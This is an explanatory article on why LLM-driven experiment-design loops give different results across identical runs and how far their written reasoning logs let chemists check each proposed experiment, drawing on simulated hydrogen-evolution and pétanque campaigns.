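# Run-to-run variability in LLM-driven experiment design, and whether reasoning logs let experts check the choices

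## How a language model runs a design loop, and what its log records

In a design loop, an agent proposes experiments, receives their results and uses them to propose the next ones. Chemists and materials scientists have run such loops for years with statistical software as the agent, often with robots doing the bench work. More recently, some groups have instead used a large language model, a program trained on text that writes its output one small piece (a token) at a time. The model has some general knowledge of chemistry and writes a reason for each choice in ordinary prose.

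A second run of the loop with the same model, prompt, data and settings will usually involve different experiments and may end with a different result. Operators often argue that this variability matters less than it seems, because each run leaves a written record from which an expert can judge every choice. The strength of that argument depends partly on what the record contains.

### One turn of the loop

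In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at the University of Liverpool had language models search for a mixture of chemicals in water that gives off hydrogen quickly under light. They used a computer model of the reaction instead of real vials, which let them repeat the whole search many times.

The design space is the set of experiments that the agent may propose. Here it has ten variables: the solid polymer catalyst P10, three dyes, two bases (sodium hydroxide and sodium disilicate), common salt, two surfactants, and L-cysteine, an amino acid that the reaction uses up as a source of electrons. The catalyst's range starts at 1 mg. Each of the other nine can range from zero to 5 mL, but their combined volume cannot exceed 5 mL. Ten levels per variable would give ten billion combinations before the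 volume limit rules any out. A large share of them produce almost no hydrogen.

The objective is the quantity to maximise, here the hydrogen evolution rate in micromoles per hour (µmol/h). The model learns all this from a prompt of a few sentences, which the group calls an "experiment card". The card states the goal and the volume limit and mentions the kinds of change available (acidity, salt, dyes, surfactants), but gives no indication of what a good rate would be. The best rate possible in the simulation is 28.37 µmol/h.

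The language model remembers nothing between calls, so the surrounding software has to supply the history. The Liverpool software, Opsight, stores each run's hypotheses and results in a separate memory, so nothing learned in one run can carry over to another. Given the card and the history, the model proposes a batch, which is a set of experiments it fixes before seeing any of their results. The software runs the batch (or, here, looks up what the simulation gives), adds the results to the history and calls the model again. In the standard Liverpool set-up, a batch holds ten experiments and a run ends after fifteen batches. The model bases the first five batches on its general knowledge and whatever literature it finds, and works from results from the sixth onwards.

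### Three ways to choose the next experiment

The usual statistical method for such loops is Bayesian optimisation (BO). It fits a statistical model, typically a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried mixture *x* the Gaussian process gives a predicted value μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which tends to be small close to mixtures already tried and large far from them. A formula then turns the two numbers into a score. Chang, Azvar and colleagues (2025), in *LLINBO*, use a common one, the upper confidence bound:

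score(*x*) = μ(*x*) + β · σ(*x*)

Bayesian optimisation runs the mixture with the highest score, which is the predicted rate plus β times the standard deviation. A larger β gives more weight to uncertainty. Suppose mixture A has a predicted rate of 12 with a standard deviation of 1, and mixture B has a predicted rate of 9 with a standard deviation of 4. At β = 0.5, A scores 12.5 and B scores 11, so the loop runs A. At β = 2, A scores 14 and B scores 17, so the loop explores by running B, the more uncertain mixture.

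BO has no information about what the ingredients are. In an earlier robotic campaign by the Liverpool group, all three dyes hurt the reaction. BO stopped adding them, but it had to learn this for each dye separately. It could not form the general rule that dyes are bad, so with a hundred dyes it would have considered each one individually. However, anyone who has the data, the fitted model and β can recompute the scores and see exactly why A scored higher than B.

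Chang and colleagues write down a single loop that covers BO alone, a language model alone and a hybrid of the two. On each turn the software fits the Gaussian process, finds the BO candidate, asks the language model for a candidate of its own and decides what to run. Delete the language model and BO alone remains. Delete the Gaussian process and the language model picks every experiment. A hybrid keeps both, and then needs a rule for combining them. Chang and colleagues offer three:

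- Toss a weighted coin, with odds that shift towards BO as data accumulate.
- Score the language model's candidate with the BO formula, and reject it if it falls short of the best available score by more than a set margin.
- Use the candidate as a hint. The software draws possible outcomes for it from the Gaussian process, keeps those that beat the highest value currently predicted anywhere, and refits with them. If none does, it drops the candidate.

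BORA, the Liverpool hybrid, runs Bayesian optimization (BO) and brings in the language model when progress stalls and uncertainty is high. The model then either proposes its own points or picks from BO's. This affects what a reader can check, because points that BO chose come with a score but no argument, whereas a language model running alone writes a hypothesis for every point.

### What the log holds

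The log is the whole record of a run. Its several layers differ in who wrote them and in whether the person running the experiments sees them. The table covers closed models, which the provider runs on its own machines and customers use over the internet.

| Layer | Where it comes from | What the user of a closed model gets |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | The model, before it answers | No readable text |
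| Summary of the reasoning | The provider | Available on request, sometimes missing |
| Commentary, hypotheses and rationales | The model, as part of its answer | Everything |
| Tool calls (searches, calculations) | The model writes the request, software returns the output | Everything that the operator's software records |
| Proposed settings | The model, as part of its answer | Everything |
| End-of-run report | The model, after the last result | Everything |

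The first two rows are based on the providers' 2026 documentation. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer models return it only on request. A prompt that tries to get the model to reveal its internal reasoning in the answer may be refused. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning tokens and returns a summary only to customers who opt in. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which the model generates full thoughts and the interface outputs a summary of them.

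Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still give access to the full reasoning text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for people who host the company's open-weight model, explains how to process this text and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer it for the time being.

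"Reasoning trace" loosely means the text recorded as an agent works towards a choice, and it can refer to any of the first three layers. Cissé and colleagues say that their software captured "full reasoning traces". For o3, the OpenAI model behind the entry discussed below, this cannot mean the raw reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users see those tokens only in summarised form. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff, in the developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, says that o3 sometimes leaves out even the summary, particularly when the request includes tools, which the Liverpool agent had. The sections that the Liverpool paper lists are a summary of initial research, hypotheses with a brief rationale and a confidence level, running summaries of lessons and next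 steps, and a closing report. The model wrote all of these for a reader, and a chemist's "reasoning log" will usually be this commentary layer.

The commentary is still informative. The supplement to Cissé and colleagues' paper reproduces passages from a run in which the researchers' notes had recommended more than 4 mg of catalyst. The model's running comments first endorsed high loadings and then, about six minutes later by the time stamps, revised that view in light of new data. A reader can date the change and look up the results that arrived between the two comments.

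Tool calls are firmer evidence than commentary. The Liverpool agent could search the web, run Python code, fetch files the researchers had attached and query its own memory. A reader with the data can rerun any calculation the agent ran. Readers need to be more cautious about using the end-of-run report as a guide to any one choice, because the model writes it after all the results are in. The report covers the initial hypotheses, the main adjustments, the key findings and recommendations for future work.

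### An entry from the Liverpool logs

In one o3 run without BO, the best rate after 50 experiments was 13.7 µmol/h. The model then wrote and ran a short program, a step nobody had scripted, to correlate each ingredient with the hydrogen rate. The correlations were +0.60 for L-cysteine, +0.55 for the catalyst, +0.33 for salt, +0.32 for sodium disilicate and +0.13 for NaOH, and strongly negative for the dyes and the surfactant SDS. The model concluded in its commentary that the remaining gains would come from tuning alkalinity and salt. It suggested adding small doses of disilicate to the NaOH, which might raise the pH and supply silicate ions that "interact favourably with the polymer surface".

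Then came the entry itself. Its title is "NaOH + disilicate synergy", and its rationale, the reason stated for the proposal, reads: "test whether combining conventional base and silicate boosts pH and interfacial chemistry". The confidence label is "medium". Four proposed points follow, all with 4.0 mg of catalyst, 1.0 mL of L-cysteine, 0.5 mL of salt and no dyes or surfactants. Only the two bases vary:

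| Point | NaOH (mL) | Sodium disilicate (mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 |

Testing the hypothesis raised the best rate, and later batches built on it. In experiment 127, the run reached its maximum of 28.37 µmol/h with a mixture that contained both bases. This logged choice is a favourable example, since it is short, specific and successful, and therefore a fair test of what a reader can establish from the log.

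### Four checks on a stated reason

"An expert can check the choice" may mean any of four things:

1. Is the stated science right?
2. Does it match the data?
3. Does the proposal follow from it?
4. Did it in fact cause the choice?

A chemist can check the entry's science with domain knowledge alone, and would confirm that disilicate is alkaline in water and will raise the pH. The Liverpool group also counts it as established chemistry that bases make cysteine a better electron donor, which is a reason to expect more base to help, though the entry doesn't mention this. A careful reader would question the claim about silicate ions and the polymer surface. It could be true, but the model gives no source for it, and "interfacial chemistry" in the rationale is too vague to be proved wrong.

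To check this hypothesis against the data, the reader needs the table of results, because general expertise is not enough. The correlations are easy to recompute, but they cannot confirm or refute a synergy between the two bases, because each one relates a single ingredient to the hydrogen rate. The reader would have to find out whether any of the first 50 mixtures contained both bases and, if so, how they performed. The correlation for NaOH is also very small, at +0.13. With 50 independent experiments, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.14, so this value is compatible with no relation. These experiments were also not independent, since the model had picked them to test its own ideas.

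The next round of commentary has a similar problem. It describes a "clear synergy" between NaOH, silicate and extra salt, and lists the best recipe as using only 2.5 mL of liquid. The amounts given for those three ingredients add up to at least 2 mL, so with the usual 1 mL of cysteine the total would be at least 3 mL. The recipe may have contained less cysteine, or the model may have made an error. The commentary is equally plausible either way, so a reader would need the results table to tell which happened.

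The reader can check whether the proposal follows from the stated reason by comparing the rationale with the settings, and some knowledge of experimental design helps. The four points are sensible. Points 1 and 2 differ only in NaOH, as do points 3 and 4, while points 1 and 3 differ only in disilicate. All four stay within the volume limit, at 2.25 or 2.5 mL. But a test of synergy needs each base alone as well as the two together, and none of the four mixtures has NaOH without disilicate. According to the commentary, the best recipe so far contains 0.5 mL of NaOH. If it has no disilicate, it could serve as the missing comparison. The reader therefore needs the data for this check too, but only that recipe's row.

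Even if the entry passes every check so far, it may not explain why the model proposed these four mixtures. The model could have raised disilicate only because it ranked above NaOH in the correlation list. It could have followed a published recipe. In some of the Liverpool runs, the model found the group's earlier paper on this reaction and took general rules from it, such as adding bases. Or it could have reproduced a pattern from its training data. Any of these might have led to the same four mixtures with the same sentence above them.

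The order of the text is only weak evidence that the rationale influenced the numbers. The model wrote the rationale first, so it could have influenced them. But the hidden reasoning came before both, and the model may have chosen the mixtures there and written the rationale afterwards.

Logging more text would not show whether a stated reason caused a choice. If a belief in a synergy caused a proposal, the model would have proposed something else given the same history without that belief. A log contains only one history and one outcome, and even the raw reasoning of an open-weight model only records what the model wrote on that occasion. Testing whether the reason mattered requires changing it, or the data behind it, and running the model again. BO is easier to check because the score that explains its choice also produced it.

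Researchers distinguish between plausible and faithful rationales. A rationale is plausible if a competent reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names what produced the choice. For example, if a model copies a recipe from a paper and then writes a neat mechanistic argument for it, the rationale is plausible but not faithful. If a model writes "adding dye because the attached notes recommend it" and the notes did drive the choice, the rationale is faithful, but no expert in this system would accept it because dyes ruin the reaction.

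How much the difference matters depends on what the reader wants from the log. A reader deciding whether to spend a day of laboratory time on four mixtures can rely mostly on the science, the data and the design, because a good experiment is worth running whatever led the model to it. But the rationale needs to be faithful if the reader wants to know why one run added disilicate and another with the same setup did not, or what the agent will propose when the results change.

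## Why two runs from the same starting point diverge

When one run adds disilicate and another with the same setup does not, their text has usually diverged earlier. The first difference may be a single word. It can come from deliberate randomness in how the software picks each token, or from hardware rounding, which affects the output even with that randomness switched off.

### Sampling one token at a time

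At each step the model calculates a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it over the others. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through an example with four tokens that score 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Suppose these are the scores for the word that follows "The next batch should vary the":

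| Temperature | base | salt | cysteine | dye | Chance that two runs pick the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities. At temperature 1, two runs with the same text up to this point would differ on this word slightly more often than they agree, even though "base" is clearly the most likely choice.

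To choose a token, the software divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It then draws a pseudo-random number from a sequence fixed by a seed and picks the token whose share of the range contains that number. The software adds this token to the text, and the model uses the longer text to compute the probabilities for the next one. If one run produces "base" and another produces "salt", the probabilities of every later token will differ between the two runs.

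### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

The softmax formula is undefined at *T* = 0 because it divides by *T*. Software that offers this setting usually takes the top-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

In practice, greedy decoding often produces different outputs from identical input. The explanation that most later work builds on is Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) reports the company's test of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. With greedy decoding, 1,000 completions of the same input came out in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. Two completions picked at random would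 match at most about 8% of the time.

Two runs begin to diverge because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A model's scores come from very long sums, and adding the terms in a different order changes the last digits.

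The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. A server processes many customers' requests together in groups, called "server batches" here to distinguish them from batches of experiments. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, split up the sums according to the size and shape of the server batch, so other people's traffic can change the last digits of a chemist's scores. Willison (2025) quotes the Thinking Machines article as calling this varying load "the primary reason nearly all LLM inference endpoints are nondeterministic", and the problem also affects servers that use other kinds of processor. Parallel threads that add numbers in whatever order they finish are another possible cause, but *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) notes that modern language models rarely use such operations when generating text.

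Mixture-of-experts models can have a further source of variation. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts, and each expert may be able to process only a limited number of tokens at once. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the experts a token uses can then depend on which other requests the server is handling at that moment. This can change the calculation itself as well as the rounding.

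A change in the last digits of the tokens' scores usually doesn't change which token ranks highest. It can when two tokens are almost tied, and a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens has many points where a near tie could occur.

### How far deterministic serving has come

Thinking Machines released kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the server batch. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now have modes based on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang integrated the Thinking Machines kernels. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels its mode a beta. It lists the models the developers have validated, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and warns that the mode may be slower.

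In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both modes by checking whether the model's scores were identical to the last bit. They varied the server batch, the way the server divides a long prompt into chunks, and two other features of how the server runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary vLLM matched in 177 of 296 server-batch comparisons, while its batch-invariant mode matched in all 296 and passed every other test. With Gemma 3 4B, the batch-invariant mode matched in 193 or 242 of the 296, depending on a software option, and in none of the 90 comparisons that varied the chunks. SGLang's deterministic mode also produced mismatches on Gemma in every kind of test. These failures may matter less than they seem to, since a changed last digit need not change the chosen token, and vLLM's list of validated models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3. The team's own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488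 comparisons across seven models.

Determinism also slows inference. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), making one of 11 simultaneous requests deterministic cut the server's total output by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second, because the whole server batch had to use slower kernels. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead, which pads server batches to a constant shape so that the server can keep most of its ordinary kernels.

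A laboratory that hosts its own open-weight model can therefore come close to replaying a run exactly, provided that every tool returns what it returned before. If it uses a closed model over the internet instead, it cannot control the server batches, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a seed usually does not solve this on a managed service. Exact replay is useful for debugging, but it repeats only one path, and the same agent might have proposed something quite different with another seed.

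### Repeated runs of general agents

Most of the careful measurements of run-to-run variability come from agents that write code, use office tools or answer questions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 attempts by agents to fix 500 real software faults from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The attempts covered three models, two scaffolds (the software that feeds the model and runs its tool calls) and two temperatures per model, with ten runs of each combination on every fault.

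With the coding model DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, the median point at which two runs first differed was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature therefore delayed the split by a sentence or two in attempts that last many steps, and it did not make the scores more stable. Within each combination, the share of faults fixed varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs, and for Qwen3-32B the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points at temperature 0. DeepSWE-preview also fixed far fewer faults at temperature 0, 20.4% instead of 31.4%.

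A different token may change only the wording, but Bjarnason and colleagues trace a case where the runs went on to act differently. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens about a fault in Django, a web framework. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. The wording was the first difference between the runs, but it may not have been decisive, because they had many later chances to differ.

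Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared actions instead of tokens. Six models did 19 office-type tasks ten times each at temperature 1.0, which gave 1,140 traces. The tools were simulated and always gave the same answer to the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Yagubyan scored two things from 0 to 1:

- The similarity of the order in which two runs called their tools averaged 0.87.
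- The overlap between the arguments they passed to those tools, such as dates and search terms, averaged 0.69. It fell to 0.52 on tasks with deliberately vague instructions.

The final written answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. When runs diverged, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time, which is less striking given that even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average.

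The argument score is more relevant to design loops because a design agent does much the same things in the same order on every turn. Runs differ in the amounts the agent submits, which are arguments. Yagubyan found that success was clearly related to differences in tool order but not to differences in arguments (a correlation of 0.12). However, many of the differing arguments in that study were equivalent, such as "Alice" and "alice", whereas submitting 0.25 mL of disilicate instead of 0.75 mL changes the experiment.

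In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times, covering ten reasoning strategies, twelve models and six tasks. On a question-answering task, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so someone who tried each strategy once would have had roughly a one in four chance of not seeing the better one win. They also compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7, and the results varied about as much at 0 as at 0.7. They conclude that token sampling does not fully explain the variation, and leave other possible causes to future work.

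A possible explanation for both this result and the coding results is that any disturbance that changes a single token can make runs diverge, so rounding may do it nearly as well as sampling. How far apart the runs end up would then depend mainly on how many different continuations are plausible under the model, which temperature does not control. If so, turning down the temperature is unlikely to stabilise a design loop.

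### How differences build up in a design loop

A coding agent works on files that are the same in every run. If it opens the wrong file first, the right one is still there to find. A design agent has only the results of the experiments it chose to run. Write H for the history after *t* batches, *x* for the next proposals and *y* for their results:

H(t+1) = H(t) + (x(t+1), y(t+1))

The next prompt contains H(t+1), so once two runs propose different mixtures, their histories and all their later prompts will differ. If the Liverpool run described earlier had begun with 50 other mixtures, the model would have computed different correlations, perhaps ranking salt above the catalyst, and might then have tested salt. BO also feeds its results back, but it picks the same mixture when given the same data, apart from any random search inside the software. A language model can propose different mixtures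 from the same data, and these then produce different data.

If two runs with the same history make the same next decision with probability 0.9, and each batch involves one decision, the chance that they agree on all 15 batches of a Liverpool-length run is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. With three separate decisions per batch, the chance of agreeing on all 45 falls to 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.9%. In either case, the runs are more likely than not to have diverged by the seventh decision. To have an even chance of agreeing throughout, they would need a probability of agreement per decision of about 95.5% for 15 decisions and 98.5% for 45.

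This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, with the same 0.9 applying each time whatever came before. That is crude, and it can be wrong in either direction:

- Some decisions are more open than others. If ten decisions are certain to match and five match with probability 0.7, the average is still 0.9, but the chance of full agreement drops to 17%.
- Agreement may persist. Suppose half of all pairs of runs start on a route where each next step is obvious, and always agree, while the other half agree with probability 0.8 at each decision. The average at the outset is 0.9 again, but 52% of pairs now agree throughout.

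The independence assumption is least accurate after the first mismatch. If decisions were independent, two runs would agree on 13.5 of 15 decisions on average, with occasional mismatches throughout. In a real loop, the 0.9 probability of agreement applies only while the two histories are identical. The runs would agree on about seven decisions on average before the first mismatch, and the calculation does not give the rate of agreement after that.

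Whether two runs count as diverging also depends on how precisely their decisions are compared. Both may well choose to try more base, but they are much less likely to choose the same ten amounts, to the nearest 0.05 mL, for each of ten mixtures.

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, define a measure that keeps counting after the first split. It takes two independent runs from the same state *s* and adds up their disagreements:

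U(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · d(a_t, a′_t) ]

The two runs' actions at step *t* are a_t and a′_t. The distance *d* is 0 if the actions are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. An agent that always does the same thing in different words scores zero. Abichandani and colleagues then trained models to keep the score low. This reduced the relative spread between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 50.5%, and improved the agents' final progress on their tasks in all eight. Training may therefore reduce variability in a way that lowering the temperature does not, although these agents did customer-service and tool-use tasks, not experiment design.

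### Different paths to the same result

The compounding arithmetic describes the paths runs take, but operators usually care more about the results, and separate runs can converge as data accumulate. Suppose one run raises the cysteine first and another raises the base first. If the hydrogen rate has a single peak, where both are high, each run can next improve the rate by raising the ingredient the other raised first. The two runs may end with the same mixture despite sharing almost no experiments.

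This works only if the agent follows the evidence and the evidence leads to the same best mixture from any point in the search. If there are several separate peaks, two runs can each improve steadily and stop at different ones. An agent can also rule out an ingredient too early. If disilicate first appears in a mixture that is poor for other reasons, the agent may reject it and never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

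Whether two runs end with the same result also depends on how many experiments each is allowed. The Liverpool run took 127 experiments to reach the best possible rate, and another run might have taken only 60. The two would have the same best result after 150 experiments each, but not after 100. A comparison of runs should therefore give the best result so far at several points as well as at the end.

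When general agents take different paths across runs, their success sometimes stays the same, as in Yagubyan's finding on arguments. In many cases in the coding study, success varied as well. On the more elaborate scaffold, DeepSWE-preview would fix 52.9% of the faults at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The result therefore depended on the run for about 37% of the faults.

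Yet that same agent's overall scores had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points from run to run, because lucky and unlucky attempts mostly cancel out over 500 faults. A laboratory that runs one campaign, like someone with a single fault to fix, gets no such averaging, so a small spread in a benchmark average is weak evidence that a single campaign would give a similar result if repeated.

### Splitting the spread into its sources

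Runs can also end differently because they began with different data. Many studies draw a new random set of starting experiments for each run, which mixes this effect with the model's own variability. The law of total variance separates the two. Let *Y* be the best rate at the end of a run and *S* the starting data:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Run-to-run variability here means the first term, which is the variance among runs that share the same starting data, averaged over starting sets. The second term is the variance between the average results of different starting sets, and it is zero if every run starts with the same data or with no data.

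For example, suppose two starting sets, A and B, are equally likely. Runs from set A end at 20 or 24 µmol/h with equal chance, and runs from set B at 26 or 30. The variance within each set is 4, and the variance between the set averages, 22 and 28, is 9. The total variance is therefore 13, of which the model's choices account for 31% and the starting data for 69%. Researchers who did only one run per starting set could estimate the total but not how much came from each source.

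To separate the terms, an analyst needs several runs from each starting set. Because each set's average is still uncertain, the variance of the observed averages exceeds the second term, on average, by the within-set variance divided by *r*, the number of runs per set. The analyst has to subtract this excess. In the example, two runs per set would inflate the second term from 9 to 11 on average without the correction.

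Potatmitis and colleagues did a related breakdown of the variance in scores on their reasoning tasks. Differences between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variance, but about a quarter remained after they accounted for the task, the system, the individual question and how well each system suits each question. Most of this remainder should come from the same system scoring differently on the same question in different runs, so rerunning can matter despite the 1% figure.

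Physical experiments add measurement noise. Let *M* stand for all the randomness on the model's side, from sampling and from the server. The variance then has three parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | S]) + E[Var(E[Y | S, M] | S)] + E[Var(Y | S, M)]

Variation between runs comes from the starting data, the model and measurement noise. A simulation that always returns the same rate for the same mixture adds no noise. In a laboratory, remeasuring the winning mixture ten times will reveal only part of the noise's effect, because noise also changes which mixtures the agent tries. One unusually high reading in the second batch can send the agent after a mixture that is no better, and every later proposal may follow from that reading. To isolate the full effect, a laboratory would have to repeat the bench work while holding the model's randomness fixed, which it cannot do with a closed model on someone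 else's server.

Inaccurate feedback can make runs diverge more. ReasonBENCH includes strategies that search for an answer by scoring partial solutions. When Potatmitis and colleagues replaced the approximate scoring with exact scoring on an arithmetic puzzle and left the rest of the search unchanged, the average result improved and the spread between runs shrank. In a laboratory loop, the measured rate guides the search in a similar way, so repeat measurements should also make runs more alike, but each repeat uses an experiment that could have tested a new mixture.

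## Repeated simulated campaigns: how widely the results spread

Repeating a campaign in simulation requires only model calls, so researchers can run the same search twenty times from the same starting point and compare the results. Several groups have done this, giving a first estimate of how much a design loop's outcome varies between runs.

### Twenty repeats of the Liverpool search

Cissé and colleagues tested five language models on their hydrogen simulation: OpenAI's o4-mini, o3, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5, and Google's gemini-2.5-flash. They compared BO alone, language models alone and BORA, a hybrid of the two. In BORA, the language model proposes the first five batches. BO then picks the batches until progress stalls, when the language model either proposes its own points or chooses among BO's. Cissé and colleagues prove in their supplement that the Gaussian process's uncertainty eventually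 falls far enough for BORA to use only BO from then on. BORA therefore shares BO's guarantee of eventually finding the optimum, but the proof puts no limit on how many experiments that takes.

The table shows the best rate after 150 experiments in batches of ten. Each row gives the mean and standard deviation (SD) over 20 runs, and the number of runs that reached the simulation's maximum rate, 28.37 µmol/h.

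| Agent | Mean best rate (µmol/h) | SD | Runs that reached the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BO alone | 11.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| o4-mini with BO | 20.2 | 4.4 | 0 or 1 (the paper gives both) |
| o4-mini alone | 19.6 | 5.2 | 0 |
| gemini-2.5-flash with BO | 20.7 | 4.9 | 2 |
| gpt-5-mini with BO | 21.5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| gpt-5-mini alone | 21.2 | 3.4 | 1 |
| gpt-5 with BO | 25.1 | 4.2 | 9 |
| gpt-5 alone | 21.3 | 4.6 | 1 |
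| o3 with BO | 25.3 | 2.9 | 4 |
| o3 alone | 26.2 | 2.9 | 9 |

The runs with language models were about as scattered as those with BO alone, but their averages were much higher. With o3 alone, two runs picked at random would end roughly 3 µmol/h apart.

The SD doesn't show that many runs finished at 28.37, the highest value possible. With o3 alone, nine runs reached that maximum, so the other 11 must have averaged about 24.4. With gpt-5 and BO, nine runs also reached it, but the other 11 averaged only about 22.4. One of those 11 ended at 12.77, and without that run the SD would fall from 4.2 to about 3.1. Some of the spread comes from software faults. In one poor gemini run, for example, the model failed to format its opening proposals correctly, and the software used random points instead.

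### A task with many right answers

Cissé and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simulation of pétanque, a game in which players throw a ball to land as close as possible to a small target ball. The agent sets seven variables: pitch, yaw, speed, spin, spin axis, release height and the mass of the ball. A score of 100 means the ball ends exactly on target. Very small changes in the variables can spoil a good throw, which makes the task hard for BO.

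| Agent | Mean score after 25 experiments (SD) | Mean score after 150 experiments (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| BO alone | 9.3 (17.2) | 52.6 (26.8) |
| o4-mini with BO | 66.2 (27.6) | 94.1 (11.7) |
| o3 with BO | 59.9 (31.0) | 98.2 (2.8) |
| gpt-5 with BO | 63.9 (35.1) | 99.2 (0.9) |
| o3 alone | not given | 99.5 (1.2) |

The measured spread between runs depends heavily on how many experiments they have completed. The gpt-5 runs had a standard deviation of 35 points after 25 experiments and less than 1 point after 150.

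The runs reached similar scores with different throws. The supplement lists the best throw from each of the 20 gpt-5 runs, and no two are the same. One run threw a 10 kg ball at 39° and 22.7 m/s with no spin and scored 99.97. Another threw a 0.1 kg ball at 28° and 31.3 m/s, spinning at about 1,900 revolutions per minute, and scored 99.94. Cissé and colleagues take this variety as a sign that the model worked the problem out instead of recalling a known solution. The variety also means that a small spread in scores can hide large differences in settings. An operator who only wants a good result can ignore those differences, but one who wants to learn which settings matter would get a different answer from each run.

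### What changes the spread

In the Liverpool runs without BO, the language model chose its own opening experiments. Cissé and colleagues instead gave o3 and BO the same 50 starting mixtures, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. From there, o3 averaged 24.6 with an SD of 3.4 and reached the optimum in 5 of 20 runs. BO averaged 12.0 with an SD of 4.6 and never reached it.

Fixing the first 50 experiments therefore did not make the o3 runs more alike than when the model chose the opening itself (SD 2.9). This suggests that much of the variability arises later in the run. However, the fixed opening was also poor, with a best rate of only 1.1 on average after 25 experiments, so the runs had more room to improve. The runs already had an SD of 1.4 at that point, perhaps because they took the 50 mixtures in different orders, which changes a language model's prompt but makes no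 difference to a Gaussian process.

BO's SD of 4.6 probably comes from randomness in how its software searches for the highest-scoring mixture, since small differences in that search can build up through the results.

Smaller batches gave better results. With fewer experiments per batch, the model sees results more often, and except in the one-at-a-time runs the opening phase was shorter too:

| Batch size | Opening experiments | o3 alone: mean (SD) | Reached the optimum | BO alone: mean (SD) | Reached the optimum |
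|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 26.2 (2.9) | 9 of 20 | 11.6 (4.4) | 0 of 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 26.3 (3.3) | 12 of 20 | 16.6 (5.5) | 0 of 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 26.6 (2.5) | 13 of 20 | 18.4 (4.7) | 0 of 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 27.0 (2.5) | 15 of 20 | 19.1 (5.9) | 0 of 20 |

The number of o3 runs that reached the optimum rose from 9 to 15 as the batch size fell to one (p of about 0.05 in a test for trend across the four counts), but the SD hardly changed. In batches of one, the 5 of 20 runs that missed the optimum averaged only about 23, so a laboratory that ran a single campaign would have a one in four chance of a clearly worse result. The opening phase changed along with the batch size, so the table cannot separate their effects.

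Results from gpt-5 varied more at higher reasoning effort. When Cissé and colleagues ran it with BO at low, medium and high effort, the SD was 2.3, 4.2 and 5.6, and the number of runs that reached the optimum was 9, 9 and 1. This pattern may not be general, because high effort gave the lower SD in a smaller test with an added instruction (described below).

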